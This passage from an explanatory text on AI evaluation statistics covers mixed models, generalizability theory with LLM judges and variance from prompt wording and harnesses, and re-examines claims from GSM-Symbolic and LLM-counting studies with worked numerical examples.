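Judd and colleagues use this approximation to calculate power, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses it to compare search systems built on language models. Baayen and colleagues were sceptical of such corrections. They noted that one commercial package offered six ways to calculate the degrees of freedom, none of them correct, which is why lme4 printed no p-values. They considered the exact number unimportant for data sets with thousands of answers. That is true when every random factor has many levels, but 2,000 answers from five models still leave about six degrees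 of freedom. The correction also fails when the model-slope variance is estimated as zero, because the degrees of freedom then rise to about 200.

*Bootstrapping whole items* does not assume a normal distribution. The team draws 200 puzzles at random with replacement from its 200, keeps all the models' answers to each drawn puzzle together, and recalculates the average drop. After a few thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. Resampling model–puzzle pairs one at a time would wrongly treat them as independent and give 1.9 points. Resampling whole puzzles gives about 2.3, so it supports a claim about new puzzles for the same five models. The team could resample the models as well, but with only five, the bootstrap understates the variance between them by about a fifth and gives little information about how an unusual sixth model might behave.

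With *Bayesian priors*, the analyst states in advance which values of each standard deviation are plausible, and the software combines this information with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for the model-slope variance instead of a single estimate that may be zero, and the interval for the effect reflects that uncertainty. Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal models usually converge with this approach, but question whether fitting an overloaded equation makes sense even then. *Bayesian linear mixed models using Stan* (Sorensen and Vasishth, 2015) provides a tutorial.

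With five models, the prior strongly influences the answer. A prior that allows very large differences between models will produce a wide interval, and one that allows almost none will bring back the narrow interval. Bayesian priors are therefore the best of the three remedies when earlier studies have measured how much the effect varies across a larger set of models, and the most open to abuse when none have. Without such studies, the team can at least report the interval under both a tight and a loose prior. It can also test any of these methods on simulated data with a known effect, which *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation* (DeBruine and Barr, 2021) shows how to do for crossed designs.

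## Test items, prompt wordings and judges as samples in AI evaluations

Benchmarks usually report one accuracy figure for each model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that this figure can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. The first two claims about the logic puzzles differ in the same way. Both quantities describe one named model, so neither depends on whether the tested models represent any others.

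### Two accuracies, two intervals

Suppose the team runs one model five times on each of its 200 puzzles, and 78% of the answers are right. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. If 0.040 of that is run-to-run noise, the other 0.132 comes from differences between puzzles. Only the noise makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, and it averages out over 1,000 answers. The choice of puzzles adds to the uncertainty of generalized accuracy:

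| Quantity | Variance of the estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.040/1000 | 0.6 points | 76.8% to 79.2% |
| Generalized accuracy | 0.132/200 + 0.040/1000 | 2.6 points | 72.8% to 83.2% |

Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy using data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). Evaluators usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, intervals based on this standard error are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the puzzle example, the standard error would be 2.6 points for both.

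NIST also fitted a logistic mixed model in which the difficulty of each question is a random effect. The model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. This added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, usually including that question difficulties are normally distributed.

The mixed model also shows why equal scores may need different follow-up work. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, models were more consistent from run to run, but their scores varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while adding runs would improve it more on the logic task.

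### Questions in groups, models in pairs

The usual standard error formula treats every question as an independent draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. In a 2024 paper on error bars for language model evaluations, Evan Miller recommended two established corrections, clustered and paired standard errors.

A *clustered* standard error treats the group as the sampled unit. Suppose the team wrote its 200 puzzles from 40 templates, five from each, and the scores of puzzles from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the usual formula gives. With one run per puzzle, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 5.1 points.

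A *paired* standard error takes into account that two models answered the same questions. Suppose model A solves 78% of the puzzles and model B solves 74%. Both solve 140 puzzles, only A solves 16, only B solves 8, and neither solves 36. If the team treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the 4-point gap is 4.3 points. If it calculates the difference puzzle by puzzle, the standard error is 2.4 points, because the subtraction cancels out whatever makes a puzzle easy or hard for both models.

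The 95% interval for A's lead in generalized accuracy is −0.8 to 8.8 points, so the lead isn't significant. But if both models always give the same answer to a given puzzle, A's 4-point lead in benchmark accuracy is exact. NIST notes that some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Sharing information between domains

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, which fits Bayesian mixed models to data where repeated runs belong to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The analyst decides which levels to treat as random and can add others, such as families of models from the same developer. They designed the method partly for tests of AI agents, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points.

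With so little data, the method relies on *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few observations. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks overall but only 4 of 10 in one domain. If the true solve rates across domains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a simple version of the calculation gives an estimate of about 61% for this domain, rather than 40%. If the model had solved 80 of 200 tasks in that domain, the estimate would be about 43%.

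Partial pooling assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst knows nothing relevant that distinguishes one domain from another. This assumption can fail in safety testing. If a developer trained a model specifically on cyberattacks, the analyst should expect that domain to differ from the rest, but pooling would pull its unusually high score towards the average. The analyst can avoid this by giving that domain its own fixed effect.

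Luettgau and colleagues also argue convincingly against basing decisions on point estimates. If a safety policy sets a limit of 25% on a dangerous-capability test, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same result. They recommend using the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit. However, their comparison with t-tests is too harsh in implying that conventional methods don't quantify the uncertainty of an estimate, since a standard error does. Their stronger objection is that standard errors are unreliable in small samples with several levels of grouping.

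### Runs that resemble each other

Repeated runs can also mislead if the analyst treats them as more independent than they are. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* starts from a Rasch model, which psychologists use for exam questions. It sets the log-odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Ordinary binomial statistics then treat five runs of one agent on one task as five independent flips of the same coin.

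An agent may do much worse on a task than its ability and the task's difficulty predict, for example because it keeps misreading one instruction. Buran and Čadek allow for this with a Beta-Binomial distribution, which in effect draws a separate success rate for each agent and task from around the Rasch prediction. The smaller the parameter κ, the more widely these rates spread. They serve much the same purpose as the pair offset Cₘᵢ in the crossed model. The variance of the number of successes in n runs is 1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1) times the binomial variance. If κ is 1, five runs have three times the binomial variance, so they provide less information than two independent runs would.

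This change markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (agents that use software tools). The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty. The rankings were therefore more reliable than claims that one agent was significantly better than another.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether non-frontier models can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, applied the same approach. Its Beta-Binomial statistical models beat the binomial ones by more than 100 units (with standard errors of about 21) on a measure of how well they predict new data. Letting some vulnerabilities separate strong from weak systems more sharply than others did not improve prediction.

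### Generalizability theory

Many evaluations use a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. A different judge or different grading instructions might produce a different score. Educational researchers have long had this problem with human examiners. In *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, a *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the examiner, the task or the occasion. A *generalizability study* estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet, and a *decision study* uses those estimates to predict the error of untried designs.

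Solomon Messing applies the theory to language models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, under the name *total evaluation error*. With N items, V wordings of the prompt, J judges and R runs, the main terms in the variance of an average score are

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NJ) + σ²(wording × judge)/(VJ) + σ²(combination)/(NVJ) + σ²(run)/(NVJR).

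This extends the variance formula for the logic puzzles. The "combination" term covers effects that recur whenever a particular judge scores a particular item with a particular wording. Three terms don't contain N, so more items won't reduce them. Messing also varies the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, but treats it as a fixed effect because outputs at temperatures of 0 and 1 differ in kind.

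### What the judges contribute

Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges graded 141 items from 12 hazard categories as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. That made 50,760 calls. The overall safe rate was 94%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Its variance came from these sources:

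| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Judges being stricter or more lenient overall | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Hazard categories | 4.9% |
| Everything else | 1.4% |

The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but some wordings made one judge stricter and another more lenient, and these changes largely cancelled in the average. With a single judge they would not cancel, so the wording could still shift the scores. The figure also covers only the judge's instructions, not how the tested model would react to a rephrased question.

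Each source's share of the variance depends heavily on how many samples of it are averaged. Run-to-run noise accounts for 21% of the variance of a single grade but less than 0.5% of the variance of the final average, because it is averaged over 50,760 grades. Differences in strictness between judges account for 0.8% of the variance of a single grade but 43.8% of the variance of the final average, because there are only three judges.

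A decision study plugs other sample sizes into the equation. Messing's shares imply these standard errors for the safe rate:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| As run | 1.9 points |
| 16 runs instead of 8 | 1.9 |
| 1 judge instead of 3 | 2.9 |
| 282 items instead of 141 | 1.7 |
| 6 judges instead of 3 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited items in the same categories | 1.5 |

Three more judges would improve precision about as much as an unlimited supply of items, for the price of doubling the number of calls.

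These projections treat the three judges as a sample of possible judges. Messing is less clear about this, classing judges as fixed and defining the target as the average over the chosen panel. But if the claim covers only these three judges and the team has used all three, their differences in strictness add no error to the average. The 43.8% belongs in the standard error only if the claim extends to other judges. The calculation should then estimate the variance between judges by dividing by two, not by three as Messing does, and should allow for having only three judges. Both changes together widen the interval from 3.7 points either way to more than 6.

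Another of Messing's experiments shows how rough an estimate from three judges can be. Nine judges, in three groups of three, graded the same 24 safety items. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 1.3% of the variance in a mixed group, 3.7% among open-weight models and 40.6% among frontier models from closed developers. Frontier judges also disagreed more about particular items. The data support Messing's conclusion that weak judges aren't the cause of the disagreement. But the 43.8% from the main study describes three particular judges and shouldn't serve as a general figure for judges in safety evaluation.

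An apparent difference between judges may also come from a bias toward one response position. When Messing asked judges which of two responses leaned further in a given political direction, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second response 91% of the time, regardless of content. This first appeared in the analysis as a large difference between judges. Once Messing corrected for response order, the overall difference almost vanished, and the judge's near-random choices appeared instead as disagreement about particular items. Messing then changed the instructions and switched to judges with less of this bias, but response order still accounted for 20.9% of the variance.

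### A pilot study before the full one

An evaluator needs variance estimates before a decision study can help, so Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings, two judges and three runs, or 540 calls. To test this, Messing compared a full study of political leanings (20,250 calls) with a subset (2,430 calls). Judges and items were the two main sources of variance in both. Judges accounted for 42% of the variance and items for 49% in the subset, compared with 54% and 27% in the full study. The shares differed mostly because the full study averaged over more items.

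The test favored the pilot, because its items came from the full study, whereas a real pilot would have to predict results for new ones. In simulations, variance components estimated from one type of model were typically off by 55% to 154% when applied to another. Even so, these estimates led to the wrong choice of improvement only 9% to 13% of the time. A pilot is therefore much better at showing whether to add judges or items than at predicting the final standard error.

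On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, the items were the largest source of variance. Following the decision study roughly halved the error in estimated accuracy for the same number of calls. Messing left out one of the five prompt wordings because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so the call limit cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording to 70%.

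The choice of which wordings to sample matters more than any statistical refinement, because it determines which wordings the claim covers. Messing's variants all keep the same task and answer format, but in an earlier study that Messing cites, changing the format alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. A paper that concludes that prompt wording contributes little therefore needs to describe the set of wordings to which that conclusion applies.

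### More data, worse intervals

On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. Messing examined what happens when language-model judges replace the voters, using 4,676 matches, three judges and five wordings. The target was the average rate at which the judges' verdicts matched the human votes, 38.9% over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. (Ties count as a possible verdict, which is partly why the rate is so low.)

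A 95% interval should contain the target 95% of the time. Intervals based on a single judge and wording came reasonably close to this with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time. The mechanism is the same as in Clark's noun–verb experiments. A single combination of judge and wording typically differs from the overall average, and a difference of about 1.4 points would be enough to explain the result. With 100 matches, the sampling error of 4.9 points hides this difference. With 2,000, the sampling error is only 1.1 points, so the interval is narrower but still centered on the wrong value. With 20,000 matches, the interval would contain the target less than 40% of the time.

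Messing's corrected intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time. But they were wider than this test required, because they also allow for new judges and wordings, while the target was an average over the same judges and wordings that Messing used. The experiment shows that the ordinary interval is too narrow, but not that the corrected one is the right width for a judge outside the panel.

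Averaging over judges and prompt wordings improves the grades as well as the intervals. On Arena matches with a clear winner, the average over all judges and wordings agreed with the human vote 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single judge and wording. In a smaller study, three judges assessed which country 50 responses favoured, and Messing compared their answers with the majority view of nine people. The judges matched the majority every time on the third of items where their answers varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. Evaluators can therefore use this variation to choose items for a person to check, although they will miss errors that all the judges share.

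Developers can also exploit noise from judges by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. With 27 equally good variants, the best score will beat the average by about two standard deviations through luck alone. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. Messing estimates that this tactic would gain about 56 points on the Arena's Elo rating scale if one judge with one wording decided the matches, 45 points with human voters and 32 with the averaged judges. At 3,464 votes per model, the expected gain would fall to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with a single judge, because more votes don't average out that judge's quirks.

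### Scores and comparisons need different intervals

If two models face the same strict judge, the strictness lowers both scores and cancels in the comparison. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes *absolute* error, which matters for a pass mark, from *relative* error, which matters for a ranking. A judge's preference for one model's style still contributes to relative error, because it affects one score more than the other.

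Messing's equation has no term for this interaction between tested models and judges, as the paper acknowledges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes one because it treats the tested system as the thing being measured. It shows that the error from this interaction shrinks only with more judges, so adding items to a single-judge benchmark cannot remove it. It also objects that Messing's approach, which treats the item as the thing being measured, assesses grading quality rather than whether the benchmark can tell systems apart. This criticism is fair for leaderboards, but AILuminate grades models against a standard, so the judge's overall strictness directly affects the result.

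A ranking of models can also depend on the benchmark used. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps. It treated models, benchmarks and scaffolds as random effects. In the main analysis, with five models, 58.8% of the random-effect variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another.

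The study also calculated a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects stable differences between models. Three alternative analyses gave 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37, with 95% intervals that ran from zero to at least 0.75. With so few models, these results can't rule out stable differences in safety, but they don't support a general safety ranking based on these four benchmarks.

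### Intervals that count only reruns

Messing surveyed 13 prominent benchmarks and studies that use models as annotators, and found that most report no measurement uncertainty. AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard publish uncertainty intervals, but these account only for the sampling of items or votes. SWE-bench and Tau-bench publish scores without intervals.

Others publish intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing cites MLE-bench, PaperBench, the testing company Vals.ai and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. OpenAI uses a similar method in the safety reports it publishes with its models, where it warns that the intervals may be too narrow. In NIST's terms, these are intervals for benchmark accuracy. Terminal-Bench 2.0's interval, for example, is correct for a claim about its 89 tasks with that setup, but too narrow for a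 claim about command-line work in general.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models with six harnesses (scaffolds). The leaderboard's intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between combinations of model and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The variation between combinations alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are tested with the same single harness, this variation contributes about 4.9 points to the standard error of the gap between them. Neighbouring models are the hardest to separate, so the top and bottom models may still be distinguishable.

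*How good is your harness?* also found that some harnesses suit some models better than others, and that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. Whether to treat harnesses as random depends on the claim. A company that has already chosen its harness needs a result for that harness, not an average over six harnesses. Some of the variation between harnesses has an identifiable cause. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that changing the harness lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

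### Nobody drew the items at random

Wike and Church's objection to Clark, that researchers hardly ever draw their materials at random, applies to every interval for generalized accuracy. But the calculation only requires the items to be exchangeable. If a team can't say in advance how its items differ from others that the same procedure would have produced, the variation between them is a reasonable guide to how much another batch would change the score. The claim then covers items from that procedure, such as "puzzles that our team would write". Items generated from templates by a program, as in GSM-Symbolic, come closest to a random sample, but only of what the templates can produce.

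If the team knows of a relevant difference, it should include that difference in the statistical model. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. A generalized accuracy for this benchmark therefore depends on its mix of chemistry, physics and biology, and a user with a different mix should weight the subjects accordingly. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models, so those labels would be a poor basis for such an adjustment.

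Exchangeability fails when developers select items by their results. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks for version 4.0, including two that were saturated (the latest models from every family solved them five times out of five). Removing saturated tasks keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but the tasks that remain are harder than the work they came from. Leaks also break exchangeability, and two of the other removed tasks had public solutions. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them and badly on new questions of the same kind, and the spread of its scores would not show this.

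### What no interval can repair

Some errors affect the whole set of items, so the differences between items don't reveal them. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.958). Every interval for the original scores, including Messing's, was centred on a figure distorted by those defects.

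Missing content is harder to fix because there is nothing to inspect. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that includes slurs and profanity but no coded hate speech. Suppose a filter catches 95% of open abuse and 40% of coded abuse, and 30% of real abuse is coded. The filter then catches 78.5% of all abuse. On a benchmark of 1,000 examples of open abuse, it would catch about 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.6% to 96.4%. Adding judges, wordings, runs or more items of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 95%.

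The remedy is to compare the items with an independent list of what the benchmark should cover. For safety tests, Messing suggests using an established set of hazard categories and reporting which ones the benchmark leaves out. Developers can also compare the length, topic and difficulty of their items with those of real users' requests.

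## Published capability claims re-tested

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024) that language models did worse on school maths problems when the names and numbers were changed. They hypothesised that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Other researchers have since re-analysed and rerun the experiment, and their results have weakened the claim.

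### One hundred questions, fifty versions each

GSM8K is a popular public set of school maths problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates and used them to generate 50 new versions of the 100-question set. They tested 25 models on the original and new sets, and 22 scored lower on the new ones. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0% to an average of 82.1%, and its scores on the 50 new sets differed by up to about 15 points. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

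To check that the drops were not due to chance, they compared each model's 50 set scores with its original score in a one-sample t-test. Phi-3.5-mini's set scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or 0.5 points, and a drop of 5.9 points looks far too large to be chance. But the test treats the original score as exact, when it comes from a single version of each of 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points. Generating more versions would not reduce that error, just as adding participants did not reduce the error from the choice of nouns and verbs.

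Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix that their results are not significant under the post's assumptions, but that they view reasoning differently. They hold that someone who truly understands a problem will solve every version that differs only in the names, so any inconsistency is evidence against understanding. This claim is coherent, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute perfect consistency, but it differs from the claim that models do worse on new versions. A model that reasons well but occasionally slips would also fail this standard.

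The published results also contain what looks like a copying error. For five pairs of models, the base version and the instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions. The largest reported drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for the base Gemma-7b, comes from one of these pairs. When other researchers reran that model, it scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the new ones. In all five pairs, the duplicated score is closer to the rerun's result for the tuned model, so it probably belongs to that model.

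### Eight significant drops out of twenty

That rerun is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the 25 models, all with openly available weights, and fitted a logistic mixed model to each one separately:

`correct ~ variant + (1 | template)`

Here `variant` is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The equation has no random slope for templates, but their bootstrap makes up for this. They refitted the model to 2,000 resamples of whole templates, keeping each original together with its 50 versions, so the spread of the results includes differences between templates in the effect of rewriting. Ten models had significant drops before they added the bootstrap, and eight did with it. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

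The results of Długosz and colleagues don't show, as they conclude, that the effect is much less common than the original study implied. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points for each model's drop. If every model had a true drop of 5.3 points and a standard error of 3.4, each test would detect it only about a third of the time, and about seven of the 20 drops would be significant. The study found eight significant drops, which fits a universal drop about as well as a drop confined to some models.

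On the other hand, 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 independent coin tosses, a result that lopsided in one given direction has a chance of about 1 in 50,000. But all 20 models answered the same 100 originals, so their drops are not separate replications. How much this matters depends on how strongly the models' sampling errors are correlated. With a standard error of 3.4 points per model, the average drop for these 20 models would have the following uncertainty:

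| Correlation between models' errors | Standard error of the average drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | 3.8 to 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 to 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | −1.0 to 11.6 |

So the average drop is probably real unless the correlation is above about 0.6, and the published tables don't reveal the correlation. A joint crossed analysis would settle the matter by fitting all the answers at once:

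`correct ~ variant + (1 + variant | model) + (1 + variant | template) + (1 | model:template) + (1 | question)`

The last term is needed because all the models were given the same 5,100 questions, and questions from the same template vary in difficulty. This analysis would give one estimate of the average drop, with an interval that allows for the shared questions. It would also show whether models really differ in how much they drop, and whether a few templates account for most of the drop. Neither Mirzadeh's team nor Długosz's fitted such a statistical model, although the rerun produced all the answers needed to do so.

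### Larger numbers and harder sums

A real drop could still come from larger numbers in the questions. In their post, Ivanova and colleagues examined the template that the original paper prints as its example. In the GSM8K question behind it, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't reproduce that question. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That gap is close to the model's reported drop, but it comes from a single template, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gap was under 1 point.

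Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the whole dataset. The largest gap between the two distributions of numbers is 12 percentage points. The reported p-value (below 0.001) was calculated as if every number were an independent draw, but the numbers come from 100 templates. No test is needed, however, because the claim is only about these two sets of questions.

The original study dismissed arithmetic errors as an explanation for the drop because models make few mistakes with numbers of this size. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, compared with the model's 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

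To control for the size of the numbers, Długosz's team summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question and included the total as a second fixed effect. Four of the eight significant drops remained significant, and again only phi-2's did after correction for multiple tests. The other drops did not necessarily disappear, because the published odds ratios suggest that the control reduced the effect, in log-odds, by only about a fifth on average across the eight models. The total is a crude measure that ignores fractions and the type of calculation, so it may understate the role of arithmetic.

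A second experiment is more informative. The team gave the eight models four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program so that the computer did the sums. Averaging the published results gives:

| Prompt | Average change on the new versions |
|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points |
| Reworded solutions | −4.0 |
| Structured solutions | −3.2 |
| Simple program | +0.4 |
| Structured program | −1.3 |

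Some of this shrinkage was bound to happen, because the team picked these models for their large drops under the original prompt, and results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when re-tested. But this selection effect should be about equal for all four new prompts, and the drop is clearly smaller with programs than with words. Phi-2 lost 17 points with structured solutions and 2 with structured programs. Writing a correct program still requires working out which calculations the problem needs. These models could mostly do that for both the new versions and the originals, which counts against the idea that they only imitate familiar solutions.

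After re-testing, an average drop of about 5 points remains in small models from 2023 and 2024, with this prompt and in English. Arithmetic probably accounts for much of the drop, and exposure to the original questions during training may explain some of the rest. The drop may be larger in other languages. MGSM-Pro, a dataset described on the website of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, applies the same method to nine languages and finds large drops in many low-resource ones when the digits change.

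### The irrelevant clause

The most widely quoted result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a different test that added an irrelevant remark to each problem. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked and mentions that five were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, with GPT-4o falling from 94.9% to 63.1%. Sampling error cannot explain drops that large, so the issue is what the items measure.

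*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original items aren't public, so Opus wrote new ones, and the large drops appeared again. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of these items and judged only 117 to be irrelevant to the answer. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, not significantly different from zero. The post correctly computes its intervals by resampling whole templates.

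The filter is the least reliable step. A second model kept 36% of the items instead of 12%, and the two models agreed poorly on which to keep. Language models may also be more likely to approve items that language models find easy, which would bias the remaining items in the models' favour. Still, the drops were small with either filter. At least for these three models, the collapse seems to come mostly from remarks that a reasonable reader might take into account.

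### Counting mangoes

Ball's team at Microsoft Research applied Clark's argument to language models directly. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, gave GPT-4 random lists made up of two words and asked how often one of them appeared. They ran 500 trials for each condition, so sampling error was at most about 4 points either way:

| List length | "How many times does 'mango' appear in this list" | Same question placed after the list | First wording, words "airedale" and "aspidistra" | First wording, 70% mangoes |
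|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

When GPT-4 counted 20 words, moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, and replacing mangoes and peaches with a dog breed and a houseplant lowered it by 19. A paper reporting that "GPT-4 counts 20 items correctly 48% of the time, plus or minus 4" would have described its accuracy for only one wording of the question and one pair of words.

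Ball and colleagues show that wording matters here, but two wordings are too few to show how much it matters in general. The data also come from a single model, now several generations old, answering without tools. So while they are good evidence for the statistical argument, they reveal little about whether today's models can count. On school maths, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* already describes the benchmark as saturated for newer models.

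The table helps explain why the effect of wording varies so much. Placing the question after the list raised the score by 8 points with 10-word lists and by 31 points with 30-word lists. The gains are much closer in log-odds, at 1.3 and 1.7, but the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points when the score is already high. Studies of easy tasks will therefore tend to find that wording hardly matters.

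### How much does wording matter?

Researchers already knew about this sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues found the 76-point swing from formatting alone in LLaMA-2-13B. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluations that use many paraphrases of each instruction. More recent studies compare wording with other sources of variation.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. An automated scorer rated how original the ideas were, and the researchers also counted them:

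| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt affected originality nearly as much as the model did, but had very little effect on the number of ideas. This is probably because five of the prompts used strategies such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas, and none were designed to get more ideas. Only four were minor rewordings of the basic prompt, one of them with spelling errors added. The 36% therefore mostly reflects differences in instructions, and citing it as the effect of paraphrasing would be a mistake. Messing's much smaller share for wording, under 0.5%, came from variants that all posed the same task, and from an average over many grades.

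Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of originality. They calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, so it applies only to the ten prompts and 12 models they tested. The share for prompts in general is much less certain, because ten is a small sample. If prompt effects are normally distributed, an interval that allows for new prompts would run from roughly 20% to 65%. The study also used only one object, so it can't show whether a prompt that works for bottles also works for bricks.

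Formatting choices unrelated to the task can affect benchmark results. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options into 48 formats. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel any preference for a position. On one dataset, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-last to first when the format changed.

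Much of this comes from the tokenizer. When a prompt labels an option "(A)", some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter into one token, so the plain "A" the model must answer with never appears in the prompt. Formats with this problem lowered accuracy by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 31 for LLaVA-OV. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL handled these formats well, and Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate.

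Rosenthal and colleagues also fitted a mixed model with a random intercept for each combination of model and dataset, and estimated that double brackets lower accuracy by 6 points on average. They included no random slopes, although their tokenizer results show that the effect differs greatly between models. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on a new model, which may lose 40 points or none. Adding random slopes would give an interval that better reflects this variation, but checking the new model's tokenizer would be more useful because the cause is known.

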